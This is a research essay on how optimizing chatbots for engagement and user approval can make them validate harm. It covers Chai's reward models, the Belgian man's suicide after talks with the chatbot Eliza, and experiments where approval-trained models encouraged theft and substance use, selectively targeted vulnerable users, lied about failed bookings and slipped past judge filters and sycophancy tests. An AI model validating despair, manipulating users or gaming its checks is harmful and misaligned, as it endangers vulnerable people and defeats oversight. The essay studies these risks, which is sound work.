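### Longer conversations and more return visits

Chai ran randomized A/B tests comparing the chatbot with and without a reward model. A reward model trained on 12 million continuation labels increased the average number of user messages per conversation by 51 percent, and one trained on the same number of regeneration labels increased it by 21 percent. The largest gain Irvine and colleagues report is 70 percent.

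Star ratings helped much less, so what Chai's users said they liked was a poor guide to what kept them talking. The best of three reward models built on the ratings lengthened conversations by about 10 percent, and the one that aimed for the full four stars had no clear effect. Users already gave four stars to 84 percent of the replies they rated, so the ratings contained little information.

A longer test followed groups of new users for 30 days. It compared three reward models with the plain chatbot:

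| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 of every 100 users would have been active on day 30 without the best reward model, it would have raised that to about 13. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so the difference between the last two rows may be due to chance.

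The reward model that most lengthened conversations improved retention the least. Keeping people in a conversation and getting them to come back are therefore somewhat different objectives, and a company could pursue one without achieving much of the other. Avoiding replies that users reject seems to have done more to bring them back than lengthening conversations did. For most users, that probably meant fewer dull or confused replies. It could also have meant fewer replies that contradicted users in despair, but Chai did not report results for them separately.

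The results on conversation length also exclude the heaviest use. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's conversations ended within ten messages, while about one in a thousand ran past 5,000. These extreme cases made the average unstable, so Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This was statistically sensible, but it removed the conversations in which emotional reliance is most likely.

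Chai's next experiment suggests that safety and engagement don't always conflict. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the chatbot on rewrites that users had suggested for its replies. Training on all the rewrites made the chatbot less safe but raised 30-day retention by 27.6 percent over the original model, compared with 20.6 percent for training only on rewrites that passed a safety filter. Adding live moderation to the version trained on all the rewrites increased its gain to 34.5 percent, the highest of all.

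However, the researchers list hate, sexual content and violence as the categories for their training filter, but not self-harm. They measured safety with a classifier for toxic language, so a gentle reply agreeing that life was hopeless would probably have counted as safe.

### The death of a Belgian man

The Belgian newspaper La Libre published the first report. Its *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) calls the man Pierre and his widow Claire to protect their two young children. Pierre was in his thirties and worked as a health researcher.

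Claire said his distress had begun about two years earlier. He set aside his doctoral thesis, read obsessively about climate change and withdrew from his family. He came to believe that only technology and artificial intelligence could prevent disaster, and he became very religious. Claire had urged him to go to an emergency department during a bad period a year earlier, well before he used the app. The psychiatrist on duty there saw no reason to admit or treat him.

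In his last six weeks he talked with Eliza morning and evening. His family read the conversations only after his death and let La Libre see them. According to the newspaper, Eliza almost always agreed with his reasoning and never contradicted him. When he worried about what would become of his wife and children, it answered that they were dead. It wrote that he loved it more than he loved Claire and that the two of them would live together "as one person, in paradise". Claire said he had raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would save humanity. In the final exchange that La Libre published, Eliza asked why he had not acted sooner if he wanted to die, and whether he still wanted to join it.

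If the excerpts are representative, Eliza did more than fail to offer a referral. Its messages presented his death as reasonable and even as a way for him and Eliza to be together, which severely validated his despair. They also disparaged his closest relationship. Belga's *We will live as one in heaven*, a news agency report based on La Libre's, adds that Eliza did not try to dissuade him when he shared his suicidal thoughts.

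Claire was convinced that he would still be alive without the chatbot, and a psychiatrist he had seen from time to time shared her view. Their opinion deserves weight because they knew him, but neither could observe what would have happened otherwise.

Other journalists were more cautious. Verheyden (2023), in *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?*, writes that his broadcaster, VRT, and the magazine Knack had known of the case for weeks but had never been able to examine the link between the chatbot and the suicide objectively. VRT had asked the family's intermediary about any earlier psychological problems, psychosis or medication. The intermediary dismissed the questions as intrusive, and VRT did not take part in the interview with Claire. Verheyden also notes that La Libre published only a very small part of six weeks of conversation. The excerpts are good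 evidence that Eliza wrote harmful things, but they do not show how often it did so or what led up to those messages.

### Reporters' tests and the founders' replies

Reporters at another Belgian newspaper, De Standaard, downloaded the app, created a character named Shirley and posed as a depressed person. Shirley tried a few times to cheer them up, then soon encouraged suicide (*Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*, 2023). The app never suggested a crisis service, but it repeatedly promoted a paid subscription for people who wanted more than 70 messages a day.

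The reporters had chosen Shirley's personality and asked some leading questions, so they partly steered the chatbot's replies. But they didn't need weeks of conversation or an elaborate pretext to get them, which makes it less likely that Eliza's replies depended on something peculiar to Pierre.

De Standaard sent a screenshot to Thomas Rialan, one of Chai's founders, who replied that the bots "are meant as friends" and that the small team was working hard on safety. A few days later he sent a screenshot of a new notice directing users who mentioned suicide to an aid organization. Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) quotes William Beauchamp, another founder, as saying that staff had "worked around the clock" on the feature after hearing of the death. When Vice tested the app with the notice in place, the chatbot still gave dangerous information about suicide to a reporter who asked for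 it directly.

Rialan also said that it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI's model, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. Both founders co-wrote the paper by Irvine and colleagues, so he was in a position to know. He accepted responsibility for the chatbot's general character but did not say that the optimization had produced Eliza's replies.

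### Whether the reward shaped Eliza's replies

Pierre's conversations took place at about the time Chai was publishing its method, so the app may well have been using a reward model to choose his replies. But Chai's paper also describes groups of users whose chatbot had no reward model, and nobody outside Chai knows which version he had. The name Eliza doesn't identify the version, because it belongs to a character, which Irvine and colleagues define as the chatbot, or underlying system, with instructions to play a part. Vice found several Elizas on the app, with different personalities.

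Those instructions are another possible cause. Lovens (2023), in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, interviewed Mieke De Ketelaere, an AI expert who had attended the interview with Claire. De Ketelaere noted that creators could make a character jealous, controlling or loving and supply sample dialogue, and she suspected that someone had been amusing themselves at Pierre's expense. She based this partly on Eliza's human-sounding exclamations, which are weak evidence because a model fine-tuned on novels would write them anyway. A jealous persona could still explain the remarks about Claire.

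The novels may explain even more. Fiction is full of possessive lovers and couples united in death, and a model that continues a story in the style it has been given could produce such lines after Pierre, a religious man, offered to sacrifice himself. If so, the lines came mostly from Pierre's own framing and the training text, and the reward model at most favored the more dramatic candidates. Chai would still have contributed, since it chose literature over ordinary dialogue because the results were more captivating. It made that choice for engagement too, but choosing training text is different from rewarding replies that keep people talking.

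Chai could investigate this more easily than most companies. It logs all conversations, according to *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023). If the app was using best-of-four selection, staff could return to each point in Pierre's conversation where Eliza replied, generate four candidate replies from the same model, and compare the reward model's choice with a random one. The reward was contributing if the chosen replies affirmed his despair more often than the random ones, but the cause lay elsewhere if all four candidates usually affirmed it. The founders told Vice they had also used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which changes the model itself, so a complete comparison would also need an earlier copy of the model. Nobody has published a test of this kind.

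Irvine and colleagues released models, code and conversation data, so outside researchers could check whether the published reward models score a reply that refers the user to help below one that agrees nothing will improve. That would show which kind of reply Chai's reward generally favored, but not what happened to Pierre.

### Safeguards and objectives since 2023

According to the safety framework by Lu and colleagues, by June 2023 Chai was screening new characters by running them through thousands of past conversations and discarding any character that a classifier flagged. It was also retraining its model frequently on recent chats, and it could use ratings and suggested replies to update the reward described by Irvine and colleagues. To track safety, it measured the share of words in conversations that appeared on a list covering hate, sex, violence and self-harm. A chatbot that mentioned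 suicide while offering help would score worse on this measure than one that agreed things were hopeless without using a listed word.

These results are from old models, and Chai's current system is certainly different. In a February 2026 press release, Chai (2026) said that a real-time classifier scans conversations for suicidal ideation, and that its AI should point people toward helplines, professionals, friends or family. According to Chai's *Safety Center*, the app is limited to adults, the system either refuses to reply or substitutes a safer response when a user's message contains self-harm content, and users who express self-harm intent get a notice about crisis services. If these safeguards work as described, they are a considerable improvement on 2023, but a user who only says that nothing will ever get better might not trigger them.

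Independent evidence is scarcer. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, the Australian online safety regulator required Chai and three competitors to answer questions about their practices from July to September 2025. In March 2026 eSafety reported that most of the four had failed to refer users to support when conversations concerned suicide or self-harm, though Chai may have been an exception. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Chai Research (Chai) compliance* (2026) lists changes that Chai said it had made or planned, including restrictions on free access and real-time redirection of some harmful prompts.

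Chai still markets itself on engagement. PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026), a company press release from July, describes the app as "designed to be the most engaging social AI" and puts its revenue at more than $100 million a year. Beauchamp calls the latest version the safest yet. Chai does not say in that release or on the safety page whether it still rewards replies for keeping users talking.

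Meta has used a related method more recently and on a larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how the company developed the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger with engagement as an explicit goal. To help select training examples, the researchers used one model that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and another that predicted thumbs-up reactions. The main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which replies were more engaging, because the researchers found users' behavior too noisy. In week-long A/B tests between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, by up to 19.4 percent on Meta's measure of engagement depth.

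## An experiment that trained models on simulated users' ratings

Nobody outside Chai can retrain its chatbot to find out whether the reward shaped Eliza's replies. In 2024, Williams and colleagues instead trained small language models on ratings from simulated users and compared the models' behavior before and after. While writing up the results, they noticed that the replies in Vice's screenshots of Chai's app resembled those of their trained models, and suggested that Chai's engagement training could be the reason. The resemblance proves little, but the experiment tests more directly than anything a company has published whether training on ratings from users who prefer validation can make an initially safe model provide it.

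### The training loop

The main experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta had already trained for safety. Each round of training went as follows:

1. The model talks to simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, had written their backgrounds and opening messages in advance.
2. A second language model puts itself in the user's place and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
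3. From a batch of 160 conversations, the software labels the ten with the best ratings thumbs up and the ten with the worst thumbs down, and ignores the rest.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes replies like the thumbs-up ones more likely and replies like the thumbs-down ones less likely. The updated model then starts the next round.

Paid raters compare pairs of replies, but someone using a chatbot usually sees only one reply at a time, so users' clicks don't come in pairs. The researchers chose KTO because it can learn from unpaired labels. They regard it as a stand-in for whatever stronger method a company might use. In an earlier version of the experiment, the model imitated the best-rated conversations. The results were similar, but the model learned more slowly and less reliably.

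In the basic version, the simulated users' ratings were the only reward. This is equivalent to setting w, the weight on the main reward, to zero in the earlier example with two reward signals. The experiment therefore shows what an approval signal can do when only the model's existing habits counteract it. OpenAI and Meta, by contrast, both combined user feedback signals with rewards for safety and helpfulness.

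### A simulated therapist and three other chatbots

The setting closest to emotional support is called therapy-talk. The model plays a therapy chatbot and first receives notes about the user, which work like a chatbot's memory of past conversations. The notes give the user's name, age, occupation, relationship status, problem, history, habits of thought and character. The user then describes their present situation in a paragraph. The model writes one reply, the simulated user rates it, and the conversation ends.

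There are twelve topics: anger, drinking, eating, gambling, impulsive decisions, neglected responsibilities, overspending, smoking, social isolation, substance use, theft and violence. Each has two kinds of user. One kind, which Williams and colleagues call "gameable", will reward a chatbot for harming them. For overspending, the rating model's instructions describe gameable users as wanting the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, and other users as wanting it to advise against it. The notes also describe gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Both kinds dislike replies that refuse to engage or sound scripted.

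The three other settings test different incentives for harmful behavior. In booking-assistance, the chatbot tries to book a ticket or a table with software that always fails, and the user can't see the error. In action-advice, the user is undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Simulated users who do it have a good experience, which can improve their later ratings. In political-questions, users prefer answers that match their ideology.

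### Encouragement after a few rounds

When every user was gameable, harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The original model had behaved well apart from some lapses in action-advice. After training, the therapy chatbot encouraged substance use, theft and violence. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of selling medication from her workplace and wanted someone to say it was all right. The trained model called her plan clever and described it as borrowing.

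The booking chatbot learned to lie to users by saying a booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip so that they would give up on it. The action-advice chatbot left out the risks of whatever the user was considering. The political chatbot agreed with even the most extreme views. Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, also became considerably more harmful, although the researchers had put less effort into tuning their training.

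The gameable users in therapy-talk were steering the model toward a bad answer, some by asking outright for permission. Before training, the model almost never gave in to such messages, and afterwards it usually did, so steering alone can't explain the difference. But the user's message still set off the behavior that training had made possible. Someone who read only the later conversations would see a user pressing for approval and a chatbot giving in, and might reasonably blame the user.

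### Targeting 2 percent of users

Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of gameable users in therapy-talk, eventually to 2 percent. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else sensible advice. The researchers report that reducing the share barely changed how often gameable users received harmful replies.

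An example with invented numbers shows why such targeting pays, and why averages hide it. Suppose that these are the average approval scores, from 0 to 1, for two kinds of reply:

| | Cautious reply | Encouraging reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gameable users (2%) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Everyone else (98%) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A model that is cautious with everyone gets an average approval of 0.792. If it encourages everyone, the average falls to 0.214. If it encourages only the gameable users, the average is 0.802. Approval among those users more than doubles, from 0.4 to 0.9, but they are only 2% of users, so overall approval rises by just 0.02 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.01.

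A large A/B test could detect a rise of 0.01, but the company would probably interpret it as a small improvement. Reading conversations might not help either, because a random sample of 100 would include an average of two with gameable users and would have a 13 percent chance of including none.

The strategy depends on telling users apart. With the numbers in the table, encouragement gets a higher expected rating only if there is at least a 55 percent chance that the user is gameable. In follow-up experiments, almost any clue was enough. When the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target the gameable users even faster than when the notes called them gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made a safety-trained model more careful.

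In another version, conversations with both kinds of user began with the same information, so the model had to infer from what followed which kind it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and in 20 percent of those with other users. The model could therefore misjudge people and encourage those who did not want encouragement. This seems especially worrying for suicidal people, who may be ambivalent and express hopelessness without wanting the chatbot to agree.

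Two percent is much more than the 0.15 percent of weekly users who OpenAI estimates show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. But Williams and colleagues argue that the number of examples matters more than the share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if less than 5 percent of its training text is about Paris. If each of the roughly 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate sent one relevant message a week and reacted as rarely as Meta's users send hearts, there would still be about 1,200 rated replies a week. This calculation doesn't estimate how many of those ratings would reward validation.

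### Safeguards that failed or moved the problem

The researchers first tried mixing safety examples into the training data. The examples came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human judgments about helpful and harmless replies, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a similar collection. Adding them did little to reduce harmful behavior, even when they made up 75 percent of the data.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter. In one, they only asked GPT-4o-mini whether the chatbot's replies were harmful. In another, they gave it a long list of principles, and in a third, they had it score harm on a five-point scale. In a fourth, they turned the rejected conversations into thumbs-down examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting.

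In therapy-talk, the judge flagged most of the harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still learned to encourage harm. By the end of training, the judge was rejecting almost all of the chatbot's conversations. Williams and colleagues think this happened because the chatbot extrapolated from ratings among the replies the judge accepted, where slightly more indulgent replies earned higher ratings than slightly stricter ones. The chatbot, on this account, kept becoming more indulgent until it gave replies that the judge would reject.

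The same could happen with despair. A judge might let through many replies that fall between "of course you're exhausted" and "you're right, it won't change", such as one that dwells on how long things have been bad and never mentions that they could improve. If users prefer each bleaker reply to the one before, removing only the worst examples may not stop the model's replies from getting bleaker.

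In the booking-assistance task, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. A user would eventually discover that a flight didn't exist, but might never realize that the chatbot had discouraged a trip to hide an error. The judge missed much of this even though it was shown the failed booking and told that hiding errors was deceptive.

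### Why ordinary sycophancy tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two public tests of sycophancy and a test for toxic language. The first sycophancy test measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether it gives more positive feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution when the user says they like it or wrote it.

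Training on users' ratings often had little effect on test scores, even when all the users were gameable. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the therapy model scored the same as the model it had started from. Adding safety examples improved the therapy model's scores, but the model remained harmful to gameable users. A company could therefore add a general sycophancy test to its launch review, as OpenAI promised to do in 2025, and still miss a model that was sycophantic only toward certain people.

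A reader of the researchers' online summary asked whether the tests would work if they included the notes that identify a user as gameable. One of the researchers guessed that the models would then look much more sycophantic, and thought such tests would be cheap enough to run regularly on users' stored memories. The tests would probably catch some, but not all, of the harmful behavior. This is a reason to give suicidal test personas a history, since a single question from a stranger may not bring out the behavior.

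The researchers had a therapy model trained with 10 percent gameable users write out its reasoning before each reply. It nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. In one case it wrote that it had to validate a man's beliefs to keep him coming back, though its training had never rewarded return visits. Such explanations may therefore not describe what actually produces a reply.

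### How much this shows about suicidal users

None of the twelve therapy-talk topics or eight action-advice topics is suicide or self-harm. Social isolation comes closest to one part of the problem, because affirming a user's wish to withdraw would discourage contact with other people. But the main results pool all the topics, so they do not show how the trained model handled isolation.

One artificial test came closer to a life-threatening situation. The researchers wrote notes about an overdependent user who had never taken a certain drug and was generally opposed to it, and added that thousands of doctors were certain it would kill him. When asked whether he should take it, the trained model recommended it in 19 of 20 replies. This shows that the model's tendency to encourage users could override an explicit warning of death, though the replies didn't validate despair, since the man had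 not expressed a wish to die.

There is good reason to expect models to resist more when the topic is suicide, because developers train them specifically to handle it, probably with more care than they devote to overspending. But the learned behavior transferred readily to topics left out of training, and sometimes to entirely different settings, as when the action-advice model lied consistently about bookings. Williams and colleagues report no test with simulated users who describe hopelessness, but the code is public, so another team could train a therapy model on the existing topics and then run one.

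The most serious objection is that the researchers simulated users who reward harm and then found that a model trained to please them became harmful. The experiment is therefore not evidence that suicidal people reward validation. Williams and colleagues reply that they set out to show that such behavior can emerge, not how often it does, and that their findings matter if even a small minority of real users give feedback like this. The 2 percent result supports that reply. Finding out how users rate replies that validate them would still require studying real people.

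In a single training run, the model learned to encourage users who rewarded encouragement and to advise caution to users who rewarded caution. The researchers' choice of users did not make this result inevitable, because the model could have kept to its safety training with everyone or become harmful to everyone.

The conversations were also very short. Therapy-talk consisted of a single exchange, and the booking and action-advice settings had two. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase much. They predict that better training methods would make manipulation over longer conversations more effective. Many of the worrying reports about real chatbots concern weeks of conversation, which the experiment did not try to reproduce.

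Williams and colleagues did not use real people because repeatedly deploying the models would have been expensive and, for these topics, ethically difficult. They point instead to a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which found that training a model on human evaluators' judgments could teach it to mislead people about whether its answers were correct. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with users than with paid raters, because a chatbot usually has no information about its rater but may have a great deal about its user.

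Meta's training on heart reactions is the nearest equivalent with real users. Han and colleagues reported that the model became more cheerful and said goodbye too early, but they reported no targeted encouragement of harm. That is some evidence that the simulation overstates the problem, or that Meta's separate safety reward worked. But they looked for changes with a sentiment classifier and by reading examples, which they admit lacks nuance and coverage, and they broke the results down by type of conversation, not by how vulnerable the user was. They also proposed using the average predicted heart score, alongside other checks, to decide whether to release a model. A model that had learned to please a vulnerable minority would get a slightly higher score.

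### Larger models and a different training method

Williams and colleagues used models that are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and it was unclear whether more capable ones would be safer. For *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in adapted versions of therapy-talk, action-advice and political-questions. Half of the users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully a model treated them than the other users.

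The effect of model size depended on the setting. In therapy-talk, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. Larger models exploited them more in action-advice and political-questions, where the correlations were +0.81 and +0.72.

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed action-advice step by step until it resembled therapy-talk. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. The results resembled those in therapy-talk only after they also added explicit notes about users' vulnerability and removed differences in how the two groups of users wrote. Larger models seemed better at acting on an explicit warning that a user was vulnerable, but also at detecting and exploiting a validation-seeking tone.

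A general chatbot that someone confides in is more like action-advice than therapy-talk, because it has not been told that it is a therapist and must infer from the user's writing what the person wants to hear. These results therefore give little reason to hope that larger models will be safer with suicidal users. However, a model with 14 billion parameters is still small, and the researchers say it is an open question whether the pattern extends to the most advanced models.

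Safety training protected gameable users in therapy-talk. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training exploited these users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no such behavior. But the protection could fail late in training. One model with 4 billion parameters showed no extra harm to gameable users for the first half of training, then became worse than the two smallest models in its family.

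This partly conflicts with the earlier finding that even the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model became harmful. The training method may explain the difference. For KTO, the ten best-rated of 160 conversations were selected, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if the simulated user rated it highly. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several replies to the same message and mostly reinforces what a model already writes fairly often. If that is the reason, the choice of algorithm affects how much of a model's earlier safety training remains after it is trained on users' approval.

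Their analysis also found that, in both advice settings, the simulated users gave lower ratings to replies that suggested a professional and higher ratings to replies that asked a question. Meta's heart-predicting model scored such replies the opposite way in the earlier example of a user having a bad day. That is only one example, but it is a reason for caution about using simulated users to show whether real people would rate replies lower for suggesting a professional.

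*PRISM-X* (2026), which compared conversations with real and simulated users, found that real users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more so. In real conversations, sycophancy on one side tended to increase it on the other, but when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so in its next message. Simulated conversations may therefore become less realistic the longer they last. This is less of a problem for therapy-talk, which has only one exchange, than for extending the experiment to the long conversations that matter most here.

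### What happens when the reward changes

*TherapyGym* (2026) describes a similar training loop, in which a chatbot therapist practices on simulated patients but is rewarded for clinical skill and safety. Training raised the chatbot's skill score from 0.15 to 0.57, according to human raters, and reduced safety violations from 0.38 to 0.20, which is still far too high for a chatbot that suicidal people might use. The two experiments differ in several other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that practicing on simulated patients can make a chatbot safer when the reward isn't the patients' approval.

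Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, also trained a model on its own conversations with simulated users, some biased and the rest benign. The model became less honest when only 10 percent of the users were biased. Unlike the changes Williams and colleagues found, this one showed up on general tests, which measured whether the model would contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Feedback from a minority of users can thus affect how a model treats everyone. However, Hu and colleagues did not test how the model replied to people in distress.

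### The theory behind targeting

A formula from Shapira and colleagues helps explain why a model can learn opposite habits at once. It applies separately to each prompt, and a prompt can include all the information the model has about the user. Suppose that a model writes encouraging replies 1 percent of the time and that the rewards are those in the table above. For gameable users, the reward for encouragement is 0.5 higher than for caution, so training with β = 10 multiplies the odds of an encouraging reply by e⁵, or about 148, and the share of encouraging replies rises to 60 percent. For everyone else, the reward for encouragement is 0.6 lower than for caution, and the share falls to about 1 in 40,000.

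The result depends heavily on the starting share. If safety training had reduced encouragement to 1 reply in 100,000, the same feedback training would raise it only to about 0.15 percent for gameable users. This is the best theoretical reason to expect replies about suicide to be harder to corrupt than replies about overspending. But a second round of equal strength, starting from the new model, would raise the share to about 18 percent. A company that keeps retraining on fresh feedback could therefore gradually weaken even strong protection, unless another reward or renewed safety training counteracts the effect.

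Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty to subtract from the reward of any reply that agrees with a user's false belief. It is just large enough to keep training from making agreement more common than it was before. If the same method applied to encouragement, the penalty for gameable users in this example would be 0.5, exactly canceling the extra approval. The researchers did not test their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

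The penalty requires a detector that can reliably recognize agreement. The researchers warn that soft endorsement is hard to distinguish from neutrality, and that a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The booking chatbot did something similar when it stopped lying and began talking people out of their trips. Endorsement of despair may be even harder to detect, since lay raters in the study by Chi and colleagues often missed endorsement even in replies about everyday troubles.

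## How real users rate replies that validate them

Williams and colleagues showed what a model can learn from invented users who reward it for harming them. Two studies tested whether real people give such ratings. Researchers at Anthropic examined the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people gave Claude, the company's chatbot. A team at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon randomly assigned volunteers to an agreeable or a disapproving chatbot and asked what they thought of it. Both teams found that people tend to approve of replies that side with them, but neither reported how suicidal people rate a chatbot that agrees life is hopeless.

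### Disempowerment potential in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed a random sample of about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They studied how often a conversation might leave someone "situationally disempowered", which means that the person holds inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Transcripts seldom show what a person values or did next, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could have such an effect, even if it didn't.

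Each conversation was rated none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of distortion potential. Reality distortion potential arises when, for example, the chatbot confirms a false or doubtful belief. Value judgment distortion potential arises when the user leaves moral judgments to the chatbot, such as whether they are a good person. Action distortion potential arises when the user hands over personal decisions, for instance by having the chatbot write a breakup message and sending it unchanged.

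The rating instructions draw a distinction close to the one between acknowledging pain and validating despair. Confident claims about things the model can't know count as reality distortion, but validating someone's feelings does not. "You're right, it won't change" would therefore probably count, while "of course you're exhausted" would not. But the category also includes conspiracy theories, self-diagnosis and tarot readings taken literally, so its totals are a poor measure of how often replies validate despair.

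Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 percent of all conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's summary of the research gives rates of about 1 in 2,100 for severe value judgment distortion potential and 1 in 6,000 for severe action distortion potential. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent. It was also more common the more vulnerable the user seemed.

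These rates are rough. To check the classifier, a person labeled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. This agreement is respectable, but 50 conversations are too few to measure errors on rare events. The severe reality distortion rate corresponds to about 1,100 conversations. If Opus had wrongly rated one in 200 of the screened conversations as severe, those errors would make up half the total. The screening model also missed some cases. In a separate check, it discarded about 12 percent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

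Users usually asked for the validation they received. In the most common pattern of reality distortion, a user sought confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on it. Anthropic describes this as people "voluntarily ceding" their autonomy and "Claude obliging rather than redirecting". In this account, users steer Claude toward validating them. That conclusion is convenient for Anthropic, which made Claude, and conversations with Claude alone can't show whether a differently trained model would have obliged as readily.

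### Approval before and after regret

Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8 percent of the ratings were thumbs up. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and this held for every kind of disempowerment.

The researchers then looked at conversations in which the potential seemed to have become real, because the user had adopted a false belief, expressed regret or described acting on the chatbot's advice. For two of the three kinds, approval fell well below average:

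| Kind of distortion | Approval when there was potential | Approval when it seemed to have become real |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgment | Above average | Well below average |
| Action | Above average | Well below average |

Most users whom Claude had persuaded of something false, such as that their neighbors were spying on them, expressed continued belief, not regret, even when they had ended relationships or lost money because of it. Unlike someone who sends a message Claude wrote and sees it end a relationship, these users didn't know that something had gone wrong. Sharma and colleagues take these users' high ratings as a sign that beliefs can become distorted without the user noticing.

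That explanation is plausible, but the method would produce part of the pattern even if it were wrong. The classifiers recognized harmful actions largely by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and people who write such things to a chatbot are likely to click thumbs down. They recognized adopted false beliefs partly by gratitude and remarks like "you've opened my eyes", which naturally go with a thumbs-up. The result for value judgments is the weakest, because the researchers found no real examples to check that classifier against.

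Still, the reversal supports Williams and colleagues' point that people rate a reply before its consequences arrive. The company also seldom learns of users' later regret. In the December sample, 13,172 conversations had moderate or severe action distortion potential, but only about 270 showed signs of an action the user regretted or that conflicted with their values. Many of the others probably ended well, but some users will have regretted what they did without ever telling Claude. If rated conversations are similar, a reward model's training data would contain a great deal of early approval and very little later regret.

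### What thumbs ratings can and cannot show

The comparison does not show that validation caused the higher ratings. The classifiers judged whole conversations, so a user may have given a high rating for a well-written email in a conversation that also contained bad advice. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply. People who confide in Claude may also give higher ratings than people who want it to fix their code, although Sharma and colleagues found a consistent pattern across subjects.

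Timing could also account for some of the difference. Approval of all conversations rose from about 76 percent in October 2024 to 84 percent a year later, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period, particularly after May 2025. If it was twice as common from May onward as before, more of the conversations with such potential would come from months when approval was higher overall. Their approval would then be about one point above average even if users in any given month rated them the same as other conversations. Comparing ratings within each month would remove this effect.

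The users who click to rate replies are also a small, self-selected group. For example, 60 percent of users might like validating replies, and 60 percent might like another kind. If users who like a validating reply are twice as likely to rate it as those who dislike it, its approval rate will be 75 percent. The other kind's rate will be 60 percent if both groups are equally likely to click. The ratings would then suggest a strong preference for validation, even though users like both kinds equally.

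Only a minority of users rate replies, which makes ratings a seriously limited measure of what users as a whole prefer. This matters less to the argument that training on ratings makes chatbots more validating, because a company that trains this way also learns only from the people who click. If those people approve of validation more than other users do, the model will still be trained to match their preferences.

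Sharma and colleagues also compared each subject's monthly share of rated conversations with the rate of disempowerment potential within that subject. The correlation for mental health and psychology was 0.92, but this does not establish that validation attracts users, because any two quantities that rise steadily over the same 14 months will be strongly correlated, whatever the reason. The researchers point out that the pattern could appear even if users disliked disempowering replies on every subject, as long as they disliked them less on some subjects than on others.

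### Whether a preference model favors such replies

Thumbs ratings affect a model only if its training uses them. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested one of Anthropic's reward models, which the company calls preference models. It had learned to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that each ended with an opening for a bad reply, such as a dubious claim to confirm or a plea to be told what to do. The researchers kept the 360 that most reliably drew disempowering replies from a model instructed to give them. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, write 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best reply from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering replies among those picked did not change much as the samples grew, which suggests that the preference model neither strongly favored nor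 strongly penalized them.

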